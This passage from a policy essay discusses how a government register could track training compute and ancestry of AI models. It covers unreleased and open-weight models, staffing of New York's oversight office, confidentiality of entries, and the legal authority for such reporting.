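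A model trained before the register existed needs a compute figure if newer models descend from it, but its developer may have lost the logs or gone out of business. Officials could enter an upper bound, mark it as an estimate, and replace it if better evidence appeared. This would overstate some totals, but leaving the old models out would count their compute as zero.

Unreleased models are a larger gap, since a laboratory can keep its best teacher model private for years. If registration is required only on public release, these models are registered too late or never. A rule could instead require developers to register a large private model once they use it to train another one. The entry would need only an identifier, a compute figure and links to the model's ancestors, not a description of what the model can do.

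Anyone can alter a model with open weights, and no agency could process an entry for every variant on Hugging Face. But most variants add very little compute. A register could exempt modifications that use less than a fixed amount of compute until a registered model descended from one of them. The developer of the registered model would then have to declare the variant and trace it back to a registered base. If the intermediate developers had disappeared, tests on the weights could identify the base, and an upper bound on compute could cover the missing fine-tuning.

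A good register would also help the many downstream developers who don't know how much compute went into their base model. A developer would submit the base model's identifier and the amount of compute it had added, and the software would report only whether the total was above or below a threshold, to keep the original developer's figure secret. A rival could still work out that figure by submitting many slightly different amounts, so the register would have to limit queries and require evidence of a real model. The public lookup that McKernon and colleagues propose shows only whether a model is registered.

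Staffing may be the most immediate problem. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that New York's oversight office gained its first full-time employee in September 2026. The portal opened seven weeks later. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has since created a separate unit to enforce the law. The register would need only four or five auditors if it covered 100 models a year and each took one auditor two weeks. But they would have to understand training methods well enough to spot a missing ancestor, and AI companies compete for the same people.

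McKernon and colleagues want governments to do this work themselves to build expertise. They warn against relying too much on the companies under inspection, citing US regulators' decision to let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft.

### Secrecy, surveillance and legal authority

A model's ancestry is more sensitive than its compute total. A list of teachers could reveal a developer's methods and suppliers, or show that it had broken another company's terms of use. Chen and Du note that Google and Anthropic reported a sharp rise in unauthorised distillation in February 2026. A company that had copied a rival's model would have a strong reason to leave the teacher out, because the entry would be evidence against it. Lawmakers could forbid the use of register entries in private lawsuits, but rivals who had lost money to copying would probably object.

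McKernon and colleagues propose fairly conventional safeguards. Officials would have a duty of confidentiality and follow recognised security standards. The EU's register of chemicals works similarly, publishing basic safety information but keeping manufacturing processes secret. A register for compute accounting could be safer still if it stored only the hashes, links and compute figures it needs. Model weights, data-centre locations and details of security measures are unnecessary and would make the register more attractive to thieves and foreign spies.

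Secrecy makes a register less accurate, though, because nobody outside government can catch false claims in it. Outsiders have caught several such claims about open models. In 2024, for example, they showed that a project called Llama3-V had copied much of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. One compromise would be to publish the ancestry of models whose weights are already public and keep the rest confidential. New York mostly keeps its incident reports secret, exempting them from the state's public records law.

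In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) are more concerned about surveillance. They ask who would verify the information, how the verifiers would earn trust, and whether government access would violate privacy or expose trade secrets. They would restrict any on-chip monitoring to a few facts, such as whether a training run passed a threshold, and bar it from collecting the training data. They would allow snapshots of the weights, though a hash would usually be enough to identify the model.

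Their main legal example is the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple help unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple challenged the FBI's authority, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court heard the case. This left open how far the US government can force a company to provide access through its own technology. A model register would be easier to defend legally if it relied on written declarations, since companies already file many of these. The same question would arise if the government required signed receipts from chips or regular access to job logs.

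The legal basis for the duty affects how long it lasts and whom it covers. The federal reporting requirement rested on an executive order, so a new president could revoke it unilaterally. State laws are harder to repeal, but Congress could override them, and none of them can compel a foreign company to disclose the compute behind a model that American developers have downloaded. McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's registrations. For a compute graph, countries would also have to agree on model identifiers and counting rules, though they could exchange upper bounds instead of exact figures.
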